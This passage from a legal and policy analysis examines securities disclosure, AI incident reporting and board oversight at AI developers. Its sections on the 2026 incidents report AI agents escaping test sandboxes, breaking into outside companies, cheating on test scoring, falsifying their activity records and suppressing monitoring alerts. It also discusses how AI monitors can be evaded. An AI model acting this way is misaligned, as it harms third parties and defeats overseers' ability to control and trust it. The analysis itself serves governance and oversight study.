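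The better argument for keeping the rule is that the SEC has already tried the alternative. It issued guidance in 2011 and 2018 under the general disclosure rules the groups want to return to, and still found that companies were disclosing too little and too inconsistently. The SEC also answered the objection about timing in 2023. The deadline starts only once a company knows enough to judge the incident material, and the report need not contain technical details that would help an attacker. Some risk of alerting criminals remains, which the SEC accepted in order to inform investors. RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules* adds that weaker enforcement might lead some companies to spend less on security.

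If the SEC keeps the rules, the groups want it to narrow the definition to incidents on systems the company controls that cause actual harm and materially disrupt or degrade the business, or are likely to. For AI developers, this could matter almost as much as rescission. The theft of a model's weights from a cloud provider might no longer count, because the developer does not control the provider's systems and its own service would keep running.

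### How the SEC's SolarWinds case ended

The SEC brought its best-known cyber case under older law. In October 2023 it sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, over the company's statements before and after the Russian attack. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed most of the claims. He rejected the SEC's theory that rules on internal accounting controls also cover cybersecurity, and he found that the claims about the company's disclosures after the attack relied on hindsight. He allowed the fraud claim to continue over the security statement on SolarWinds' website.

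That claim never reached trial because the SEC agreed on 20 November 2025 to dismiss the whole case permanently. The SEC said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Engelmayer's ruling still supports fraud claims over specific, false statements about a product's security. The ruling did not settle any question about Item 1.05, which did not exist when the attack happened.

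The dismissal does suggest that the SEC is less willing to bring such cases. Two commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had already objected in October 2024, when the SEC penalised four companies for misleading disclosures about the same attack. They wanted the SEC to treat hacked companies as "victims of a crime, rather than perpetrators of one". That objection is reasonable for a company whose weights are stolen, but it is weak for a developer whose own model did the hacking.

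### What the SEC had changed by December 2026

Item 1.05 and Item 106 were both still in force in early December 2026, and the SEC does not appear to have proposed changing either. But its chairman, Paul Atkins, opened a review of Regulation S-K in January that may lead to such a proposal, and Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* lists a simpler Item 106 among Uyeda's suggestions.

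The SEC worked on other disclosure rules in 2026. On 29 May it proposed rescinding its climate rules, which had never taken effect, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). In September it proposed abolishing the rule that lets shareholders put proposals on a company's ballot, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). In November it addressed executive pay, and the list of amendments in its *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not include Item 106.

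A less noticed SEC proposal could matter more for model risk. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026) describes a 19 May plan to keep the fullest reporting duties only for "large accelerated filers", a category that no company could enter in its first five years after listing. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, warned the SEC that companies outside the category could omit risk factors from their periodic reports. If the final rule also applied to companies that listed in 2026, Anthropic could apparently omit its risk factors, the passages most likely to mention a dangerous capability, from those reports until 2031.

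### Proposals for an AI incident rule

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to add an AI incident item to Form 8-K, modelled on Item 1.05, and to require companies to report each year on how they govern AI. Their examples of material incidents include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that a company must correct for many customers. They think the cyber rule has worked, "in combination with strong SEC enforcement", though the SEC dropped the SolarWinds case a month after they published.

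Their rule would cover the third hypothetical case better than Item 1.05 does, because it would apply no matter whose computers were in danger. A model's attack on a stranger would be reportable if it had material effects on the developer's business. But they deliberately base reporting on consequences for the company and not on "abstract" capabilities, so the rule would still not cover the biological-weapons test.

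In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee drafted a recommendation that companies report how they use AI and how their boards oversee it. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports that Atkins rebuffed the idea, saying that existing rules already require companies to disclose anything material. Those rules require such disclosure only in some filings at some times, and none sets a deadline of days for disclosing an AI incident that falls outside Item 1.05.

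Politicians have been more interested in reports to the government. On 25 June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give developers seven days after discovering certain dangerous incidents to notify the Commerce Department. The bill would also make them report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). No securities rule or proposal described here would do that. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) recounts that in October a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. Federal practices for handling incidents followed within days, but they were voluntary.

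Reports to the government suit model risk better than disclosures to investors in one respect, because officials can ask how many deaths a model might cause regardless of the cost to shareholders. But they would do less to inform directors, because a manager could send the Commerce Department a report that the board never sees. Item 106 at least requires the company to state, in a filing its directors sign, how they are supposed to learn of cyber threats.

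## How would these rules apply to the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic, Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had entered outside systems during tests. These break-ins were alignment failures because nobody at the companies had asked for them, but the models also needed a dangerous capability, skill at hacking.

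### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and the other was a research model it never intended to release. It had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its products or its customers' data.

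OpenAI let three outside researchers from the AI evaluation group METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

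The dates below matter most for the directors. They come largely from OpenAI's own account, because the researchers did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents in a hacking test | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
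| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service; they made repairs, and hacking tests resumed | Incident responders; the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages to one another |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody, by OpenAI's account |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
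| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack | Security staff, then executives |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | Everyone, including any director who had not yet heard |

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents, and in August it found a fourth from January. In all four, the model was attempting a hacking exercise built by an outside partner. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

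Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and it used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped once it had identified the accounts as real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

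In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September, after further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. A director who heard only the July explanation would have misunderstood the problem, since correcting a network setting does not make a model less reckless.

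Less is public about the other two companies, Meta and Google. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reported Meta's confirmation, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) reported Google's.

### Did the developers commit a computer crime?

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says that if a foreign state had deliberately done what the AI agents did to Hugging Face, he thinks it would likely have been a criminal violation of the act.

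Criminal liability depends on whether the access was deliberate. Prosecutors cannot charge a model, because it is not a legal person. They can charge a company, but its criminal intent normally has to come from a person acting for it. OpenAI's staff meant their agents to attack a practice target, and Anthropic believed its models couldn't reach the internet. Congress raised the standard from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986 to exclude mistaken and careless access. Even the act's offence of recklessly causing damage requires the access itself to be intentional.

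A prosecutor might try to attribute the model's apparent intentions to the company. Calling the model an "agent" doesn't help much, because a legal agent is a person who acts for somebody else, and the standard American restatement of agency law treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. If a court accepted the argument, OpenAI would probably be worse off than Anthropic was over Opus 4.7, because OpenAI's agents recognised that they were exceeding their task, whereas Opus 4.7 assumed that the company it attacked was part of the exercise. If a human contractor had assumed the same, it might be an honest mistake about permission.

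Intent would be easier to prove if staff had seen an attack and let it continue. If OpenAI's engineers had noticed on 11 July that agents were inside Hugging Face and had kept the test running to collect more data, the unauthorised access would have been partly their choice. California's computer-crime statute generally requires knowing access, which should be a little easier to prove than intent. The published facts don't fit either standard. OpenAI's responders knew by 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service, but they made repairs before the tests resumed, which looks careless at worst.

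On those facts, shareholders probably can't use computer-crime law to show the breach of positive law that makes an oversight claim easier to bring. Directors' liability in Delaware depends so heavily on illegality that the lack of human intent protects them too, even though it doesn't reduce Hugging Face's loss.

### Did the AI statutes require a report?

KQED concluded that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes this kind of safety evaluation. The first reason holds for most of the statute's categories, since there is no sign that anybody was hurt.

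The second category in SB 53, a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, is more doubtful. The exclusion applies only to tests designed to provoke that behaviour, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had studied how to falsify the records of their own activity, and about 7% of the evaluated records contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. The agents were trying to fool whatever scored the test, and a court might or might not regard that scoring as monitoring.

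The deception would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The fact that hundreds of agents attacked a real company together is decent evidence of that risk, but the falsification itself was minor. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have argued that no report was required, though a cautious company would have filed one anyway.

A clearer duty to report might not have helped Hugging Face. Even if the alert of 27 June had been a reportable discovery, the 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, during the attack. By the time OpenAI understood what had happened, it was about to tell the public. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force, and its definition of an incident is essentially the same.

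The companies' own frameworks could matter more. A developer that promised in its published framework to isolate its models during internal testing, but failed to do so, would have violated SB 53 whether or not the resulting incident was reportable.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to keep them secure, assess their systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether or not the developer intended a break-in. The Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, the day before its enforcement powers began, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

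The Commission's AI Office later sent both companies formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the AI Office could open formal proceedings that month, though the decision might slip to January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

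The companies have a serious defence. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers these events, and that some of them point to its exemption for research. That exemption suits OpenAI's research model, which was never meant for sale. It is less convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the agents ran a version without the usual safeguards. Anthropic says it regularly runs such exercises before releasing a model, which helps its case. OpenAI may also point out that the break-ins at Hugging Face happened before the Commission could impose fines.

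If the Commission finds a violation, a shareholder could cite it as a breach of binding law, and a fine would be a direct loss to the company. Opening an investigation does not establish a breach or a loss.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

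Under Bonta's theory, the state does not have to prove that anyone intended the attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms or endangers the community. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

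*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes California Attorney General Bonta rejecting "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" at a press conference. It also quotes him as saying that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

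OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also defended the company's response, which included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His point about other laboratories has some force as a complaint about fairness, but it may hurt OpenAI's legal case, because a danger that the whole industry has identified is foreseeable.

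OpenAI's better argument is that it had built a sandbox, and the agents escaped through a software flaw that nobody had known about. But its own staff had found agents misusing the same internal service twice in the two weeks before the attack. The state seems to have the stronger argument that some escape was foreseeable, though not necessarily that a coordinated attack on another company was.

Nuisance is a harder claim to make, because the main victim was one private company and the law protects the public. Bonta therefore emphasises the danger to critical infrastructure. California courts have been fairly receptive to such arguments. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous.

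The named defendants are OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit company, not their directors, and a win for the state would not prove an oversight claim. Foreseeability depends on what a careful company would have expected, whereas an oversight claim requires bad faith. The phrase "ignored or missed" covers both deliberate disregard and carelessness, and only deliberate disregard would help a shareholder. The phrase may also refer to engineers several levels below the board.

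The deception claim could be more useful to shareholders. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. If directors knew that was false, a shareholder could argue that the directors had let the company break consumer-protection law, without having to show that lax testing was itself illegal.

In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups use the same statute to seek a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They allege a wider pattern that includes unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Neither this case nor California's is a derivative suit, so if the plaintiffs won, the companies would have to pay money or face restrictions,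 and would recover nothing from their directors.

### Was it material, and did it require a Form 8-K?

OpenAI and Anthropic had no duty to file a Form 8-K about these events between July and September, because both were still private. Anthropic described its incidents in the prospectus it published in October.

If OpenAI had been listed, it would probably have had a cybersecurity incident to assess. Its agents had taken over an internal service, and on 19 July they gained administrator control over part of its cloud systems and access to tokens for the service that stores its secrets. That endangered OpenAI's own systems, as the SEC's definition requires. The SEC could also reasonably treat the agents' escape and their break-in at Hugging Face as related occurrences, because the agents had to defeat a control on OpenAI's network to reach Hugging Face. OpenAI maintains that the attack on its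 infrastructure did not contribute to the break-in.

Materiality is harder to judge. Products kept working, and the main model involved was not for sale. But OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model on 25 July, and a reasonable investor might well want to know that a company selling AI agents had lost control of several hundred of them. A cautious securities lawyer would probably have advised disclosure. OpenAI told the public two days after the alert, faster than Form 8-K requires.

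Anthropic's incidents fit the SEC's definition less well. The models didn't have to bypass any controls because the connection was already open, and the systems at risk belonged to others. If Anthropic found a similar incident now that it is listed, it would still have to consider whether its earlier statements had become misleading, but Item 1.05 probably wouldn't apply.

Meta and Alphabet were already publicly listed. Both earn most of their money from advertising, so a brief intrusion into a few outside companies would rarely be material to their investors, even if it was disastrous for one of the victims.

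### Would the warnings count as red flags?

California Attorney General Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He was describing the company, but an oversight claim against directors requires a red flag that reached the board, clearly indicated illegality or impending damage, and was closely connected to the harm that followed.

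The alerts of 27 June and 5 July may fail at the first step, because OpenAI describes engineers and incident responders handling them. OpenAI says that teams reported regularly to executive leadership once the full response began, and that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee provides board-level oversight of safety. Neither statement establishes when a director first heard about the agents. Anthropic's directors had to know about its incidents by the time they took responsibility for the prospectus, but that does not establish when they learned of them.

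If the alerts never reached OpenAI's board, a shareholder would have to argue that the directors had no proper system for hearing about escapes. The existence of a safety committee makes that argument difficult, as it did in the second Boeing case. The Teligent ruling could help the shareholder somewhat, because a committee that hears only what managers choose to pass on may not be enough. OpenAI's plans after the attack include rules on which kinds of misbehaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test. A shareholder would cite these plans as evidence that OpenAI had lacked such rules, but a court would probably agree with OpenAI that they show good faith.

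From 21 July, OpenAI's directors could hardly deny knowing about the risk, because an attack on another company by OpenAI's agents is about as clear a warning as a board can receive. But a single incident followed by a serious response does not show bad faith. OpenAI ended the tests, brought in outside investigators and expanded its monitoring, which is far more than most boards have needed to show.

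A second incident would put the directors at greater legal risk only if it resembled the first. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, a disclosure that Bonta cites in his suit. A court might treat this as the same problem of uncontrolled agents, or as a different one that the July attack did not foreshadow. Suppose instead that agents escaped from another hacking test next spring for much the same reason. The directors would be in serious legal trouble if they had not discussed the repairs since July, but they would probably win if they had reviewed progress every month, even though the repairs had failed.

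Incidents at other companies are weaker warnings. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens across the major developers in a report published before the end of July, but the Citigroup directors escaped liability despite plenty of public bad news about their industry. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) was a more specific warning, because it encouraged other laboratories to search their records as Anthropic had. Directors who never thought of doing so were at most careless, but those who considered it and told staff not to look would be much closer to bad faith.

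Anthropic's January incident shows the limits of these rules. For about seven months, nobody at the company knew that a model had broken into real systems, so the board had no warning to ignore.

### What a shareholder would ask to see

A shareholder making a books-and-records demand to investigate wrongdoing must show a credible basis for suspecting it. California's complaint and OpenAI's own concession about early signals would probably be enough. The useful papers would be those that show:

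- whether the board had decided which safety incidents managers must report to it, and how quickly;
- whether any director heard about the events of May and June before the tests resumed on 7 July;
- what the directors learned between 19 July and their next meeting, and what instructions they gave;
- at Anthropic, whether the board received the corrected explanation in September;
- who checked public statements about the safety of testing against what the staff knew.

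The answers to some of these questions should be in the minutes, and the absence of the others would also be informative. The on-call staff's advice of 27 June is more likely to be in messages and incident logs, which are now very hard to obtain under Delaware law.

OpenAI's structure also makes it harder for shareholders to inspect the Safety and Security Committee's minutes. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation, which has no shareholders, and owning shares in the for-profit company that the foundation controls gives no obvious right to inspect the foundation's minutes. A shareholder could more easily obtain papers that the committee had shared with the company's board.

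Many shareholders would be unable to sue because they bought their shares too late. Under section 327 of the Delaware Code, a shareholder who brings a derivative suit must generally have owned shares when the alleged wrong happened. People who bought Anthropic shares in November therefore can't sue its directors on the company's behalf over their oversight in July. Employees and early investors can, but they have less reason to antagonise the company. The Attorney General doesn't need to own shares, and if he sues, he can seek emails and logs that a shareholder would probably never see.

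## What are the boards of AI developers told about their models?

The public does not know what OpenAI's directors had heard about escaping agents before July 2026. Developers publish some of the rules on what their boards should be told, mostly in their safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires every large developer to share employees' safety disclosures with its directors each quarter. Most other arrangements for informing boards are voluntary.

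| Developer | Who reports to whom | When, and on what | What the directors decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer report to the board and the trust | Risk reports every three to six months; staff complaints about breaches of the policy every quarter (board only) | Changes to the policy, and risk reports that depend heavily on comparisons with other developers' models |
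| OpenAI | Company leaders report to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Safety evaluations for major releases | The committee can delay or halt a release |
| Google DeepMind | Safety staff report to internal councils | When a model reaches an alert threshold | Nothing specified |
| Meta | Research and product teams report to a leadership team | Before a release | Nothing specified |
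| xAI | Named "risk owners" are responsible for each risk | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

The last three rows describe frameworks that the companies published in 2025.

### Anthropic

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company's specialists write a risk report every three to six months. It covers test results, safeguards and whether the benefits of the models justify the remaining risk. After colleagues criticise the draft, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors.

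So the directors usually hear about a decision after managers have made it. The 2024 and 2025 versions of the policy required managers to share a decision to deploy a model before acting on it, while the current version requires them to share it "promptly". If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between two risk reports, it has to publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require anyone to show it to the directors first. They may well see it anyway, since *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes a board safety and risk committee that helps oversee model safety.

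The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. For example, the company might argue that releasing a model that could help someone make a weapon adds little danger because other developers' models can already do the same. If that argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the trigger more broadly, as a decision "partly based" on such an argument. Sending this argument to the board is sensible because it is the one a company under competitive pressure would find most tempting. But the policy does not name anyone to judge how large a role the argument played, so that judgment presumably falls first to the two executives who made the decision.

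Other parts of the policy give the board information that managers might prefer to withhold. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports, whether or not an investigation confirmed them. Managers must tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go directly to at least one director. At least 200 employees also read the full risk report, which would make it awkward to give the directors a softer version.

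Since April 2026, the policy has required regular briefings for the trustees and has let them request an outside review of a risk report and veto the company's choice of reviewer, according to Anthropic (2026). The briefings cover model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. No rule requires a briefing before each launch, and there is very little public evidence of what the trustees are told in practice. The recent appointees are distinguished in fields other than testing AI models. Ben Bernanke, whose appointment Anthropic announced in 2026, ran the US Federal Reserve, and Chris Stubbs, appointed in October, is an astrophysicist (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Stubbs can presumably follow a statistical argument more easily than most directors can.

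Anthropic's prospectus lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. As executives, they need no briefing. Reports to the board are for the other directors, who depend on the Amodeis and their staff for most of what they learn.

### OpenAI

OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee in May of that year. The committee initially included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and could only make recommendations to the full board. A few months later the company made it an independent committee under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor. OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter told the Associated Press the committee's work covers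 "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots that damage people's mental health.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The committee can then overrule that decision.

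There is some evidence that this works. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified about the delays the committee had caused and said that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. A committee that can delay a launch by asking for more data has a good chance of getting it.

Because the briefings are tied to "major releases", they would not have covered one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The framework lets the committee demand other reports, but its members would have had to know there was something to ask about. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. The group also found no public sign that the committee has its own staff, although its members are part-time.

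### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework sends plans for dealing with a dangerous model to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Meta's framework of the same month leaves the decision about release to a leadership team, which can approve it, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. xAI's August 2025 framework assigns named employees to particular risks. None of them gives a role to the directors of the listed parent company.

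Those directors may still hear about model risk. Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, so they may describe fuller arrangements for informing their boards in the confidential papers they send to the AI Office. But at companies this large, a board can spend a whole meeting on advertising or rockets, leaving no time to discuss a dangerous capability.

A regulator can require a board to set aside time for a particular subject. Meta's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission requires it to keep an independent privacy committee of directors, which managers must brief every quarter on how the company handles users' data. Meta's 2025 AI framework doesn't require anyone to tell the directors whether its models could help to make a weapon.

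### Which of these promises are binding?

SB 53 binds a large developer to its published framework, so a promise in that framework to inform the board should be valuable to a shareholder. But the two developers with the fullest arrangements for informing their boards have put much of the detail in other documents. Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 separately. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, partly because it largely covers models released to outsiders, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used in-house.

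Anthropic would not necessarily break SB 53 if it stopped sending its directors quarterly updates on complaints. It would break the law if its SB 53 framework also promises those updates, or if it kept telling the public that directors received them and this was materially misleading about how it manages catastrophic risk. A shareholder could still use the broken promise as evidence that the directors had a reporting system and let it lapse, which is close to the second part of the oversight test.

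### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. After employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he returned within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker).

One of them, Helen Toner, gave examples in a podcast interview the following year. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If she is right, the board could not tell how well those processes were working, because its main source had misinformed it about what they were.

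The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI and finished in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the directors had dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal and that they had acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

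The review addressed why the board acted, and a board can lose trust in its chief executive without having a particular danger in mind. The summary does not settle whether Altman gave the directors accurate information about safety processes. The review therefore does not refute Toner, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Her account is not conclusive either, because she was a party to the dispute.

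The directors suspected that Altman, their main source, was unreliable, and they had no staff or auditor of their own to check what he told them. They could have investigated quietly first, as the review implies, but they would have needed the cooperation of people who worked for him. Instead they used their strongest power and dismissed him, but he soon returned as chief executive.

### Between a test result and a director

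Even an honest company can fail to give its board important information. Anthropic determined in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". If the directors had been shown a slide with only the conclusion that the model "does not cross the threshold", the slide would have been accurate but would have omitted the caveat, which they most needed to hear. Anthropic published the caveat, so its directors could have read it, but directors of a company that publishes less would depend on whoever wrote the slide to include it.

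Test results also depend on how hard the testers tried. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model attempt a task several times and keeping the best answer. This can matter enormously. Suppose a model completes a dangerous laboratory protocol in 5% of single attempts, and that attempts succeed or fail independently. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is:

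1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

A director will probably find "5%" reassuring but not "64%", although both figures describe the same model. The higher figure is more relevant if a criminal could try repeatedly and recognise a good answer. Directors need to ask how many attempts the testers allowed, but they don't need to do the arithmetic themselves.

Technical language makes such questions harder to think of, and the people who could explain it often want the model released. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the executive responsible for the company's growth approves the safety assessment before the directors consider it. He can mislead them without lying, by describing the safeguards at length and the doubts in a sentence. Anthropic's rule that the directors also receive colleagues' criticism is a good defence against this if they read it. Directors can have interests of their own too. Not For Private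 Gain notes that two directors who recently joined OpenAI's boards run companies that are significant customers.

Information can also reach directors late. OpenAI's security tool raised its alert on 27 June, and the agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. A committee that met every quarter could have done its job perfectly and still heard about both events at the same meeting. Outside review is slower still. When Anthropic has to obtain an outside review of a risk report, it sends the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The directors could therefore approve a report more than a month before the reviewer commented on it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having the review finished first.

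### When AI monitors AI

Developers increasingly use AI to monitor their models, because agents produce far more activity than people can review. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI-development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. A board that relies on such a system will learn that a model is behaving dangerously only if another model detects it.

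In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in March 2026, the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that the legal standard for directors' oversight stays the same when a model does the monitoring. Directors do not have to understand how the model works, and they are not liable for missing a warning it never produced, because they could not have consciously disregarded it. They do have to try in good faith to ensure that somebody validates the system and reviews it regularly, and that its alerts reach people who can act on them. In his view, Delaware's protection for directors who rely on experts does not cover blind reliance.

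His most useful idea is that evidence of a faulty monitor can be a red flag. A fall in the number of alerts, or a conflict between the monitor's findings and reports from regulators or whistleblowers, may be as worrying as a sudden rise in alerts. Directors who learn that the monitor is missing problems and keep relying on it could be showing conscious disregard.

Matera is writing mainly about companies that use AI to detect fraud or check compliance. An AI developer has a further problem, because the models it monitors may be able to interfere with the monitoring. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts. If alerts fall by half, a director cannot tell from the number of alerts alone whether the models are behaving better, the monitor has become worse at spotting trouble, or the models have learned to avoid the monitor.

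A better figure for the board would be the share of known violations that the monitor catches. If engineers planted 200 examples of forbidden behaviour in the logs and the monitor found 150, the directors would know that it misses about a quarter of violations like those. It might miss a larger share of violations that the engineers had not thought of. The directors would also need to know how much of the models' activity the monitor covers. As Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A director who had heard only that the company monitors its agents' reasoning would have wrongly believed that those tests were monitored.

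The difficulty grows if AI also writes the safety assessments. Anthropic recognises that, once models can automate most AI research, they may do much of the analysis behind a risk report and may be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends very high standards of proof at that point. Directors will find those standards hard to apply if every document they receive has passed through the models they are supposed to scrutinise.

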